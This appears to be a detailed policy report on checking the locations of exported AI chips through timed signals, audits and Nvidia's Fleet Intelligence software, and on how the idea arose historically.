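These tests timed the connection to the host machine, not a signed reply from the AI chip, and nobody tried to disguise the machines' locations.

The most cautious accuracy estimate, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the figure from a Tech Times report. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, so the system would have to account for every other source of delay to within that time. Even then, it could not reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city, so a company could move its chips to an unapproved building across the road and still pass the check.

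### Satellites, audits and random returns

Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay. GPS can locate a receiver to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and the owner controls what the receiver picks up. IAPS reports that researchers built a device to imitate GPS signals for about $200. Europe's Galileo satellites offer signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned plan suggests using these signals near difficult borders, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

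An on-site audit can cover chips that are switched off, in storage or cut off from the internet, but audits are infrequent. In the earlier example, one officer visited 100 of a region's 400 sites each year, so a site could expect a visit about once every four years. Visiting all 400 every month would cost $24 million a year, assuming $5,000 a visit.

Landmark servers are cheaper to run. IAPS first estimated that the world would need several dozen at most, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year after installation. Fifty servers at the higher price would cost $325,000 a year. The later estimate is 100 to 500 servers costing up to $12.5 million a year, nearly 40 times as much. If the servers checked a million chips every month, that would still be only about $1 per check, excluding the cost of investigating chips that did not reply.

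Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or another official office. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be nine in a data centre with 2,000. If BIS requested nine more each year and the owner had diverted 400 of the 2,000, there would be about an 87 per cent chance each year that BIS would ask for at least one missing chip.

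| Method | Main cost | Chips it can cover | When it could reveal a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Landmark servers and follow-up | Those that are switched on, connected and able to sign | At the next check, perhaps within a day |
| Satellite positioning | Receivers and antennas | Those with a clear signal and an honest owner | Almost at once |
| On-site audit | Inspectors' time and travel | Any at the site, even in crates | At the next visit, perhaps years later |
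| Random return request | Shipping, spare chips and trained staff | Only the few that officials select | Within two days of a request |

Researchers disagree about random returns. Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness "high", the same as on-site inspections and signal delay. CSET assessed five types of check, including mail-in inspections, and found only physical inspections and signal delay good enough. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others fell short on security. A smuggler might be able to fly one chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 48 hours, or send a convincing replica, though doing so for every request would be expensive and risky.

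CSET also compared the costs of inspections and signal delay in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This strongly supports signal delay under a wide range of assumptions, but a simulation cannot establish how often a determined smuggler would fool each method. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

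### Nearby borders, silent chips and older models

The closer a landmark server is to China, the faster a chip must reply to show that it is not there. A server in Singapore can accept replies that take up to 13 ms and still rule out Hainan, whatever connection the smuggler uses. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply through fibre in less than 1.4 ms. An ordinary internet connection may add 5 ms of delay, which would exceed that limit.

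Landmark servers therefore have to be much closer to the chips in places such as northern Vietnam, ideally with a direct connection to the data centre. IAPS expects a few servers to be enough for each of several distant regions, including South America and Western Europe, but thinks parts of Asia and Eastern Europe may need one for each major city. If the servers still can't verify a chip's location, inspectors would have to visit.

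Avellar and Grunewald note that chips in transit or storage cannot reply, so a diversion on the way to the data centre would not be detected immediately. A smuggler in Shenzhen could also run the chips on a private network disconnected from the internet. The chips would then be missing from the records, but nothing would show that they were in Shenzhen.

The unsigned plan would have owners report when they resell chips or take them out of service, which would make it easier to tell why a chip isn't responding. Honest owners could then explain most missing responses, but a smuggler would have to lie to officials, who could check the report.

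Older chips are harder to include. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the attestation used in its location service only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware can do more than the service supports, but somebody would have to provide and maintain the software for each older model. For chips without a usable key, signal delay could at best locate the host machine, and a physical fingerprint would give weaker evidence of which chip was inside.

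*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that officials must find old chips before adding equipment to them, and would have to rely on owners' reports, intelligence and whistleblowers. It estimates that a device fitted alongside the chip could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. New chips with better security would probably add at least two years.

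### A field trial that could settle the dispute

Some people outside the chip industry also doubt that location checks are feasible. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complex and often opaque systems. The demonstrations so far cannot settle this because they involved few machines and no one determined to evade the checks.

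A useful trial would take place in working data centres. An independent laboratory could recruit 40 of them in Singapore, Johor, northern Vietnam and the Gulf, with different internet providers, firewalls and generations of chips. It would check every chip daily for three months and publish how many chips at their declared locations failed to reply in time, why they failed and how many hours staff spent investigating. The laboratory should fix the time limits before the trial begins. Otherwise it could loosen them until every correctly declared chip passed, without noticing how far away a smuggled chip could then be and still pass.

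At the same time, a separate team would act as smugglers. It would move some of the Johor chips to Hanoi, which is slightly farther from Singapore than Hainan is, and try to make them appear to still be in Johor. The team would need full control of the buildings and networks at both ends, a realistic budget and permission to open the hardware. The laboratory should not know which chips had moved.

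If 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 1 per cent. But one reliable method would matter more than the average success rate, because a smuggler could repeat it on thousands of chips. The laboratory would need to report each successful method, what it cost per chip and whether the makers could block it with an update.

If nearly all honest chips in Singapore and Johor replied within 13 ms, and the smuggling team failed without stealing keys, the industry could no longer call the method infeasible there. If honest chips often missed the limit, an audit might be a better requirement for those sites. If the team succeeded only by extracting keys in a laboratory, the cost per chip would show whether smuggling could still be profitable.

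## What chipmakers built before any law required it

Some opponents of the Chip Security Act accept that companies can have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, and object only to Congress requiring it. Nvidia's conduct over the past year is the best available test of whether companies would check voluntarily. Without any law requiring it, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring its chips in December 2025, and by the end of November 2026 was telling cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to use it.

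### A maintenance tool called GPU Health

The software began as a way to keep data centres running. Nvidia first offered it to selected customers as GPU Health (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the processors Nvidia sells as AI chips). Nvidia told them it would help catch overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, although the dashboard address in Nvidia's *Accessing Fleet Intelligence* still contains "gpuhealth".

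In its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia described an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. The software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia also repeated its position from August that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. The announcement did not mention smuggling or export controls.

The press was more interested in tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cited a Reuters report that the software could estimate a chip's location. When Tom's Hardware asked about it, an Nvidia spokesperson mentioned only monitoring "fleet health, integrity, and inventory". According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

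Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence for general use in May 2026, for free. Its early users included Lambda and IREN, which rent out AI chips. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the tool for catching faults early, the purpose Nvidia had advertised.

### What the software collects

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the customer logs in to a dashboard to see its own machines. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends.

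Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data and gives a reason for each item. Some items identify the machine, such as its public internet address and each chip's serial number and firmware version. The rest are a stream of readings, including temperature, power draw, memory use, traffic between chips and how busy each type of arithmetic circuit is. Nvidia wants the serial numbers for warranty claims and repairs, but an inspector could compare them with a seller's shipping records.

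The readings could also help an auditor estimate the share of peak performance a chip achieves, which is an input to compute accounting, without relying on the operator's guess. They do not include the renter's name, so the auditor would still need the operator's customer records.

### Which chips can prove their identity

In the post announcing general release, Nvidia explains how attestation works in Fleet Intelligence. The agent requests firmware measurements from the chip, which signs them with a key that Nvidia certified. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the customer requests it.

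Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this check. Fleet Intelligence also accepts chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not verify their identity. A later update, described in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, added the still older A100 and the L40. With any of these older chips, a dishonest operator could in principle alter the agent to report serial numbers from machines that were no longer there.

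This gap is serious because several of the known smuggling cases involved H100s or A100s. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s could have enrolled them all without Nvidia receiving a signed statement from any of the chips. The gap will shrink as data centres replace older chips.

### Three possible sources for a location

Nvidia explains the attestation much better than the location in its documents. By September 2026 the release notes mentioned a "location" field, previously called "geoLocation", but did not explain how the service fills it in. The information could come from the customer, the machine's internet address or timing.

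The operator assigns each machine to a "compute zone", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as a group of machines in similar places, such as one data centre or country. In that version, operators created the zones on the dashboard. Under Nvidia's later instructions, the operator passes the zone to the agent when enrolling the machine. Either way, the zone is self-reported, so an operator in Shenzhen could enter "Johor".

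An internet address is only slightly harder to fake than a label. Commercial databases match addresses to countries, but a smuggler can get a Malaysian address by sending all traffic through a rented machine in Malaysia.

A location check based on timing would be much harder to fool. According to the Reuters report, Nvidia's software measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and locates a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation does, but Nvidia's list of collected data includes no such measurement. The list doesn't disprove the report, because Nvidia's servers could time the messages themselves, but outsiders cannot use it to check how the location function works.

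Suppose the Malaysian company in the earlier example enrols its 2,000 chips, all Blackwells, and then ships 400 of them to Shenzhen. It leaves the agent running on those servers and sends their traffic through a relay in Johor. The chips pass attestation because they are genuine Nvidia chips with genuine firmware. Their label and internet address point to Johor. Only the extra delay from the relay could reveal the move, and only if the service measures it and sets a strict enough limit. The integrity check that Nvidia describes would not detect the move, because it does not establish a chip's location.

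### Who sees a missing chip

The company could also switch off the agent on the servers that held the 400 chips it had moved, and the dashboard would then show those machines as offline. Customers can choose to have offline machines removed from the active list after a period they set, but the machines still appear in inventory reports. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* shows that each entry records when the machine was enrolled and removed, so an inspector could ask what had happened to the missing ones.

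Someone has to ask the customer for the data, because the customer controls the dashboard, decides how long to keep records (365 days by default) and produces the reports. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 says customers can use the tool to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits, but it does not say that Nvidia will alert BIS when 400 chips stop reporting.

Nvidia can now digitally sign inventory reports to make them harder to falsify. According to Nvidia's instructions, a valid signature proves that its service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would stop an operator from passing off an edited spreadsheet to an inspector, but it would not show whether the labels in the original report were accurate.

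A signed report can also be incomplete. According to the user guide, customers can filter a report by compute zone, machine group or tag, so an operator could request one that left out the suspicious machines. An inspector would need to know which filters the operator had used, or get the full list from Nvidia and compare it with the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia had shipped.

Because the data sits on Nvidia's servers, Nvidia could also find it harder to deny knowing about a diversion. That gives the company a reason to examine the data, but it could make its lawyers wary of collecting it.

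### From an option to a condition

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had started requiring computing companies in Southeast Asia to register with its Fleet Intelligence tool to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The requirement was meant to give Nvidia another way to see where its chips were, as Washington grew more frustrated with smuggling through the region.

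Partner status is valuable to a company that wants Nvidia's support and a public association with it. A smuggler may care much less, since the rule as reported did not stop anyone from buying chips through a reseller without becoming a partner.

A few days later, as described earlier, Representative Foster said that Nvidia had privately called the tracking in his bill feasible. Nvidia could truthfully have said this while doubting that timed signals would work everywhere, because the bill would also accept inspections and company declarations.

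Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia was not already adopting such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If he does, companies that resisted a location check could face a requirement closer to the renewable licences some researchers have proposed.

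### The announcement of 30 November

The requirement for foreign neoclouds followed a turbulent month for Nvidia. Huang resigned over his Megaspeed connection, and the board brought him back 11 days later, on 23 November. The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule while he was gone. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the board acted after hearing from senior US officials, and that an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him would continue.

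On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the remote-access rule worldwide. It created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to Huang and the board, but had not yet filled it.

Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement would begin, which chips it would cover, what would happen to a company that refused, or whether BIS would receive any data outside an audit.

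The most important detail is which chips the requirement covers. If it covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, every enrolled chip can sign its own reports, but older chips are left out. Including Hopper chips would raise the total, but some of the reports would be unsigned. Nvidia also did not say whether the requirement applies to chips that neoclouds already own or only to new orders.

The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how many chips could have been enrolled. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia did not say how many of the enrolled chips were outside the United States, where the smuggling risk is, or how many belonged to American companies such as Lambda.

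The requirement would cover some smuggling routes but not others. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the kind of customer it would cover. It would not cover a reseller that never runs a data centre or a manufacturer that buys chips for its own use, because neither is a neocloud. An American-owned cloud company in Johor also seems to fall outside it.

### Huang before the Senate

In May 2025, days after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. By then, prosecutors had charged the Super Micro defendants and one had pleaded guilty, so his earlier claim would have been very hard to defend under oath.

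The senators were reluctant to give Huang credit for the change. According to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with the most sensitive American technology "without perpetual oversight" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that other lawmakers also accused him of lying about those sales.

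In its announcement three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it trusted Congress to decide, with the administration, which chips could go to countries of concern and how many. It also supported a law to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The announcement was vaguer about location checks. Nvidia said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling, but in the passage on Fleet Intelligence it did not endorse the Chip Security Act or any other requirement to verify locations. A company can support a law on remote access, which binds all its competitors, and still prefer to write its own rules for tracking chips.

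### AMD, Intel and Google

Nvidia's choices are weak evidence of what other chipmakers would do without a law. AMD is the closest comparison because it also sells AI chips through server builders and resellers, and so has the same difficulty tracking them. AMD and Intel both make server processors that can sign statements about the software they run, so both companies know the basic technique of attestation. Both also belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed blanket mandates in March 2026.

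Unlike Nvidia, Google has long kept most of its own AI chips in data centres that it runs, and rents them out from there, so it doesn't need a signal to know which country those chips are in. CNAS reported that Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised them. It is harder for Google to know who is renting them. If it sells more chips for use in other companies' buildings, it will face the same problem as Nvidia in locating them.

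Intel's licences for unlocking processor features, mentioned earlier, show that a chipmaker will build and run a remote control system when it can charge customers for it. None of these features was designed to catch smugglers. They suggest that rivals could build a location check fairly quickly, but not that those companies would force customers to use it.

### Why did Nvidia act?

Nvidia's actions have at least three possible explanations: it acted responsibly without being required to, it was trying to head off a law, or it was selling customers something they wanted anyway. The dates help distinguish between them.

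| Date | What Nvidia did | The pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Announced optional monitoring software | The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for seven months |
| May 2026 | Released Fleet Intelligence free of charge | A House committee had approved the bill in March, a week after the Super Micro indictment |
| Early November 2026 | Reportedly required it for partner status in Southeast Asia | Washington was increasingly frustrated with smuggling through the region |
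| 30 November 2026 | Announced a requirement for neoclouds outside the United States | The remote-access rule had just taken effect, and Huang was about to face Congress |

Nvidia built most of the software to meet its customers' own needs. It had learned from running its own large fleet of chips that a single fault could slow a whole job, and it built the tool from monitoring programs that data centres already used. Most entries in the release notes concern alerts, charts and error codes. One update fixed a fault that had given GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers, which would matter even more to an export inspector than to a repair team.

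But customer demand explains the location function less well. A data-centre company knows where its buildings are and does not need Nvidia to time signals to them. If Reuters was right about the timing, Nvidia probably added the function to answer questions from someone other than its customers. Customer demand does not explain the compulsion either, since a company that wanted the tool for its own reasons would use it without being required to.

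Political pressure better explains why Nvidia made the tool mandatory. Nvidia left it optional for almost a year after the first announcement, then imposed two requirements within a month, the second a day before Huang's closed-door interview with House members. The timing is suggestive, but several pressures arrived together, and Nvidia may have been responding to the Chip Security Act, the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the scandal around Huang or the new rule on remote access. The remote access rule is already law, and it gives Nvidia a straightforward commercial reason to help buyers in Malaysia qualify for licences.

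*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. He also worried that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and slow sales to customers who had already passed background checks. His company's interest in the tool depends on a licence requirement, so it is hard to count as evidence that the market alone would have produced the same result.

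The case for voluntary action is still stronger than it was a year ago. Nvidia has a working tool, has persuaded some customers to use it, and can change its terms of sale faster than the government can write a rule. Under the June 2026 text, the final rule might not appear until December 2027. If Nvidia enforced its requirement in early 2027, foreign neoclouds would have location checks for most of a year before the law required them.

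An optional location-verification tool mainly attracts honest customers, so its value against smuggling depends on whether Nvidia makes enrolment a condition of sale. Nvidia has yet to show that it will refuse an order from a large customer that declines to enrol. Refusing would lose it that customer's revenue, while much of the benefit of stopping a smuggler would go to the public. Nvidia could also relax its own requirement once Congress lost interest, which it could not do with a statute.

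### Records that would separate the explanations

Monthly enrolment figures by country and chip type would be the most revealing data, and Nvidia already has them. If most of the 100,000 chips were enrolled before November 2026, and most belonged to companies that would not gain a licence by enrolling, customers probably wanted the tool for maintenance. If enrolment rose sharply only where Nvidia or the government had imposed a condition, customers enrolled because of the conditions.

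The number of enrolled chips also has to be compared with the number shipped. If Nvidia had shipped 500,000 Blackwell chips to foreign neoclouds, 400,000 of them might be enrolled by the summer of 2027. Even with 80 per cent enrolled, any smuggled chips would probably be among the other 100,000. Nvidia would have to publish how many of those it had traced, and how many customers it had stopped supplying because they refused to enrol.

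The fate of the Chip Security Act in Congress could help show how much the threat of a law, rather than other pressures, led Nvidia to impose its requirement. If negotiators drop the act from the defence bill and Nvidia still enforces the requirement a year later, fear of the act was not the main reason. AMD is another useful comparison, because the act would cover its chips too but it has had no scandal like Huang's. If AMD imposed a similar condition before any rule took effect, the prospect of a law would look important, but if only Nvidia did, its own troubles would be the likelier cause.

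An outside audit would show both whether the tool works and whether people use it. The auditor should start from Nvidia's and the server builders' shipping records, because a list from the neoclouds could leave out the missing chips. The auditor could then pick 500 enrolled chips at random and send inspectors to find them. If every chip was at the location the service gave, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.6 per cent.

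A second sample should come from chips that Nvidia shipped to foreign neoclouds but that never appeared in the service, or went offline and never reconnected. Inspectors would expect to find some in crates, under repair or in buildings with no outside connection. If they could account for nearly all the chips, Nvidia would have strong evidence that its own checks were enough. If many had disappeared and Nvidia had kept supplying the same customers, Congress would have a good reason not to leave the checks to the company.

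## Whether the policy or the technique came first

Nvidia wrote its monitoring software for maintenance and made it compulsory only when Washington was pressing the company about smuggling. The research on checking chips also has mixed origins. Perhaps the October 2022 controls created the demand for it, because once it was illegal to send certain chips to Shenzhen, people needed a way to tell whether they were there. Perhaps researchers already wanted to govern AI through its hardware, and export control gave them a use for the idea. Or perhaps engineers had already built all the parts for other customers, and the controls gave someone a reason to combine them.

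If export controls created the demand for location verification, much of the work on it could stop when a future administration relaxes them. If researchers had the idea first, Congress should ask whether location checks are the best remedy for smuggling or just the one that was available. If the technique's parts are decades old, the Semiconductor Industry Association will find it harder to dismiss it as "new", though nobody has yet tested it against smugglers.

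### Parts from card fraud, cloud storage and game consoles

The timed question and answer goes back to at least 1993, when the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published distance-bounding protocols. They wanted to stop fraudsters from relaying messages between a checking device and a distant card. A smuggler who runs a relay in Johor for chips in Shenzhen is using a similar method.

O'Gara and colleagues cite attempts since 2001 to estimate distance from internet delay. The closest precursor to a chip location check is probably a 2013 paper by Gondree and Peterson about data in the cloud. Some countries have data-residency rules, which require certain records to stay inside their borders, but a customer who rents storage cannot see where the provider keeps the files. Gondree and Peterson proposed asking the provider timed questions that it could answer only by reading the stored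 data, so a nearby computer without the data could not answer instead. A location check on a chip works the same way, with a secret key instead of the data. O'Gara and colleagues adapted their diagram of how several servers could locate an AI chip from the 2013 paper.

Companies also wanted attestation for reasons other than export controls. Microsoft (2020) pointed to the secure co-processors that protect payments on mobile phones and stop cheating on game consoles. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, more than six months before the first controls that October, with security features for companies that rent computers in someone else's data center. Chips take years to design, so the controls cannot have been the reason for those features.

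Online gambling and financial sanctions also created a market for location checks. In February 2026, GeoComply, a company best known for confirming that online gamblers are where betting is legal, published a paper with an advocacy group in support of the Chip Security Act. The paper, also called *The Chip Security Act*, notes that the US Treasury's sanctions office recommends location data to keep financial companies from serving people in sanctioned countries. GeoComply has a commercial interest in extending the idea to chips, but the paper acknowledges that satellite positioning, which works for phones and laptops, doesn't suit AI chips, which need timed signals. Gambling and sanctions therefore supplied experienced sellers and a legal precedent more than the technique itself.

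### Export controls that followed the machine

Officials were trying to keep track of exported goods long before they controlled AI chips. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* (2021) describes licences for machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut precise metal parts for cars, aircraft and, sometimes, nuclear weapons. According to officials CSIS interviewed, BIS allowed some of these machines to operate only under certain conditions. In other cases, in an early, paper-based version of compute accounting, the customer had to print a record of what the machine was doing, and the reports went to BIS for review.

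Manufacturers later built checks into the machines. Vernyi reports in *Machine Tools as WMDs* that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted relocation detectors in 2001 to machines it exported to Asian countries, and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. A machine that has been moved will not restart until the manufacturer issues a new password.

Yamazaki Mazak followed in 2007. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), the company wanted to prevent resale to countries and businesses prohibited under American and Japanese export laws. The president of its American arm acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a detector. Another manufacturer, DMG MORI, writes in *Export control* that it fits all its machines with similar GPS-based equipment to detect relocation, because an owner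 might resell a machine without permission or go bankrupt.

In the machine-tool industry, the law clearly came before the technique. The makers named export law as their motive, although Vernyi praised Citizen and Mazak for going beyond what it required. Nvidia's conduct in November 2026 looks much less original by comparison. The machines also needed the manufacturer's password to restart, so the detectors acted as a kill switch, which Nvidia says it will never build.

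In the defence act for the 1998 fiscal year, Congress similarly required the Commerce Department to check on powerful computers after their export to a group of countries that included China and Russia. Supporters of the Chip Security Act are now using the same annual bill to seek mandatory checks on AI chips. Companies told CSIS that they already tracked sensitive products and would notify the government immediately if a mainframe appeared in Iran.

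### What people proposed before October 2022

Researchers had also begun thinking about AI hardware before the controls. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage and colleagues looked for ways to let AI developers prove their claims about their work. They recommended security features for specialised AI chips, suggested that cloud providers extend their know-your-customer checks to the misuse of AI, and asked at least one laboratory to attempt a "comprehensive" accounting of compute. With such accounting, an auditor might notice that a company had far more computing power than it said it had used on a project.

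Seven months later, on 9 November 2020, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted a related idea to BIS. They proposed that technology companies build export rules into their products, using "hardware roots of trust" (protected circuits that other security features rely on) and tamper-resistant tools. The products would keep checking users and uses after delivery. The two companies objected to controls based only on performance, because the same hardware could help to develop a medicine or a weapon. BIS nevertheless based its October 2022 chip controls mainly on performance.

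The submission does not fit a simple order of events, because it came 23 months before the chip controls but answered a BIS request for comments that followed from a 2018 export control law. Microsoft and OpenAI were responding to existing policy while trying to prevent stricter rules.

The CSIS study, which Microsoft also paid for, examined a combination of security hardware, software updates, identity checks and a remote off switch. Most of the experts CSIS interviewed thought the combination would suit a small group of products, such as machine tools. CSIS also considered 5G base stations and supercomputers. It reported that the system could not be built into microprocessors and so would not help control exports of finished chips.

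That judgement is strong evidence that location checks on AI chips were not an established idea before a policy called for them. CSIS was studying how to track exports, with money from a company that wanted to promote the technology, and it still ruled out the product that Congress now wants to track. CSIS was considering a separate security chip that a manufacturer would add to a larger machine, whereas Nvidia built the keys into the AI chip itself.

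Some policymakers had already identified AI chips as a target. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended export controls on particular uses of high-end American AI chips, along with reporting requirements, to prevent human rights violations. The recommendation concerned how buyers used the chips, which a location check cannot show.

### What officials asked for

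The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first asked the public about technical limits on AI chips in October 2023, when it included seven questions at the end of its revised rule. In one, it asked for "technical solutions" that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models. BIS could then exempt chips that used them from the controls.

The question included an example in which a manufacturer would sell up to 256 AI chips as a set that could transfer data in or out at no more than 1 gigabyte a second. Each device would sign its messages to the others with a secret key stored in tamperproof hardware. BIS wanted to know how hard such a limit would be to evade, how long it would take to bring to market, what it would cost and whether anyone would buy the product. BIS also asked cloud providers how they would recognise a customer who was developing a powerful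 model.

A year after the first controls, BIS was publicly asking for help to limit what chips could do. None of the seven questions was about how to find chips after their sale, including those that had gone missing.

The request visibly influenced research. The subtitle of RAND's January 2024 paper on renewable licences and fixed sets of chips comes almost word for word from the heading of BIS's question. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to Bureau of Industry and Security BIS request for comments* repeats the heading too. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, welcomed the question and used its reply to introduce a new project on on-chip governance. Experts at CNAS (2024) published a response to the request in February 2024, and CSET answered the question about cloud providers.

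RAND was responding to BIS, but BIS's example was too specific to have started from nothing. Someone had already considered the size of the set, the speed limit and where to keep the keys. It is unclear where these details came from. Officials may have worked them out themselves, consulted researchers or chipmakers, or gone back to the Microsoft submission, which had recommended hardware roots of trust three years earlier.

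Later licensing programmes relied on simpler evidence, such as the inventories at trusted data centres that Avellar and Grunewald describe, and the laboratory tests and customer screening for H200 sales to China. Researchers proposed location checks in detail before any official request for them. IAPS published its design in 2024, Senator Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025, and the White House recommended exploring the technique that July.

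| Date | What happened | Main purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Cryptographers publish distance-bounding protocols | Stopping relay fraud |
| 1997 | Congress requires checks on exported high-performance computers | Export control |
| 2001 | A Japanese machine-tool company fits relocation detectors | Export control |
| 2013 | Researchers propose timed checks on cloud storage | Confirming where data is |
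| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting | Proving developers' claims |
| November 2020 | Microsoft and OpenAI propose hardware checks to BIS | Avoiding broad export controls |
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 | Selling AI chips, with protection for customers' data |
| October 2022 | BIS imposes the first AI chip controls | Limiting China's military and AI development |
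| March 2023 | Shavit proposes monitoring chips used for training | Verifying rules on AI training |
| October 2023 | BIS asks about technical limits on chips | Exempting less dangerous products |
| 2024 | IAPS proposes timed location checks for AI chips | Catching diversion |
| May 2025 | Senator Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act | Catching diversion |

### From training runs to missing chips

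Five months after the first controls, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to verify compliance with agreed rules on training large models. Inspectors would compare memory snapshots with training records, much as in the method Petrie and Aarne later described. Officials would also monitor the chip supply to prevent hidden stockpiles.

Shavit mentioned the new export controls, but suggested that if the United States and China could agree on acceptable uses for AI chips and verify compliance with his system, they might be able to prevent further restrictions or reverse the existing ones. His main model was the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which inspections allow countries to use a dangerous technology for peaceful purposes. He also assumed that a cheater would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply, which describes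 a government under a treaty better than a smuggler.

By January 2024 the priorities had changed. CNAS (2024) put the enforcement of export controls first and left international agreements for later. In December 2024, CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who had the chips after export, so the government had to apply its controls to everyone. Six months later, Grunewald and Fist focused on smuggling itself, citing six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling.

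Press coverage probably contributed as much to the demand for location verification as the controls did. When BIS asked its questions in October 2023, the same two researchers still thought that smuggling was small in scale. The October 2022 rule made a chip's location legally important, but later reports of large smuggling deals made checking it seem urgent.

However, the flexHEG designers and several other teams were still writing about the older aim, treaties, in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald now treat export control as practice for treaties and hope it will improve verification, since methods that work on smugglers could later help monitor international agreements on AI. Shavit had hoped instead that verification would make export controls less necessary.

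### Motives, money and borrowed words

Researchers' stated motives mostly support the view that the controls created the demand for location checks. Ansari argues that hardware mechanisms are needed because the controls assume more than anyone can verify. O'Gara and colleagues also connect location checks to export controls and diversion. But stated motives are weak evidence here, because researchers in this field write for policymakers. A researcher who had wanted secure AI chips since 2020 would have had good reason to mention smuggling in 2025, because that was what Congress cared about.

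The growth of the field is also hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and interest in almost every kind of AI policy then rose. Suppose that papers on chip verification increased from two in 2021 to 20 in 2024, while papers on AI governance as a whole increased from 200 to 2,000. Both would have grown tenfold, which would not suggest that export controls had any special effect. The useful comparison is with growth in research that does not depend on the controls, such as methods for testing models.

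The subject certainly had more money and staff after 2022. The British government funder ARIA commissioned the flexHEG series, another funder issued a call for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, and an August 2024 workshop brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The workshop write-up by O'Gara and colleagues lists James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch, as a member of the Future of Life Institute. This suggests that the institute had staff working on the subject after expressing interest in it to BIS. But much of the flexHEG work was about treaties, so its funding cannot be attributed simply to export controls.

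Whether the policy or the technique came first is a little easier to judge for companies. GeoComply was selling location checks to other regulated industries before anyone proposed them for AI chips, and it is now looking for a new market. The prospect of a law explains only why a company like this is interested in chips.

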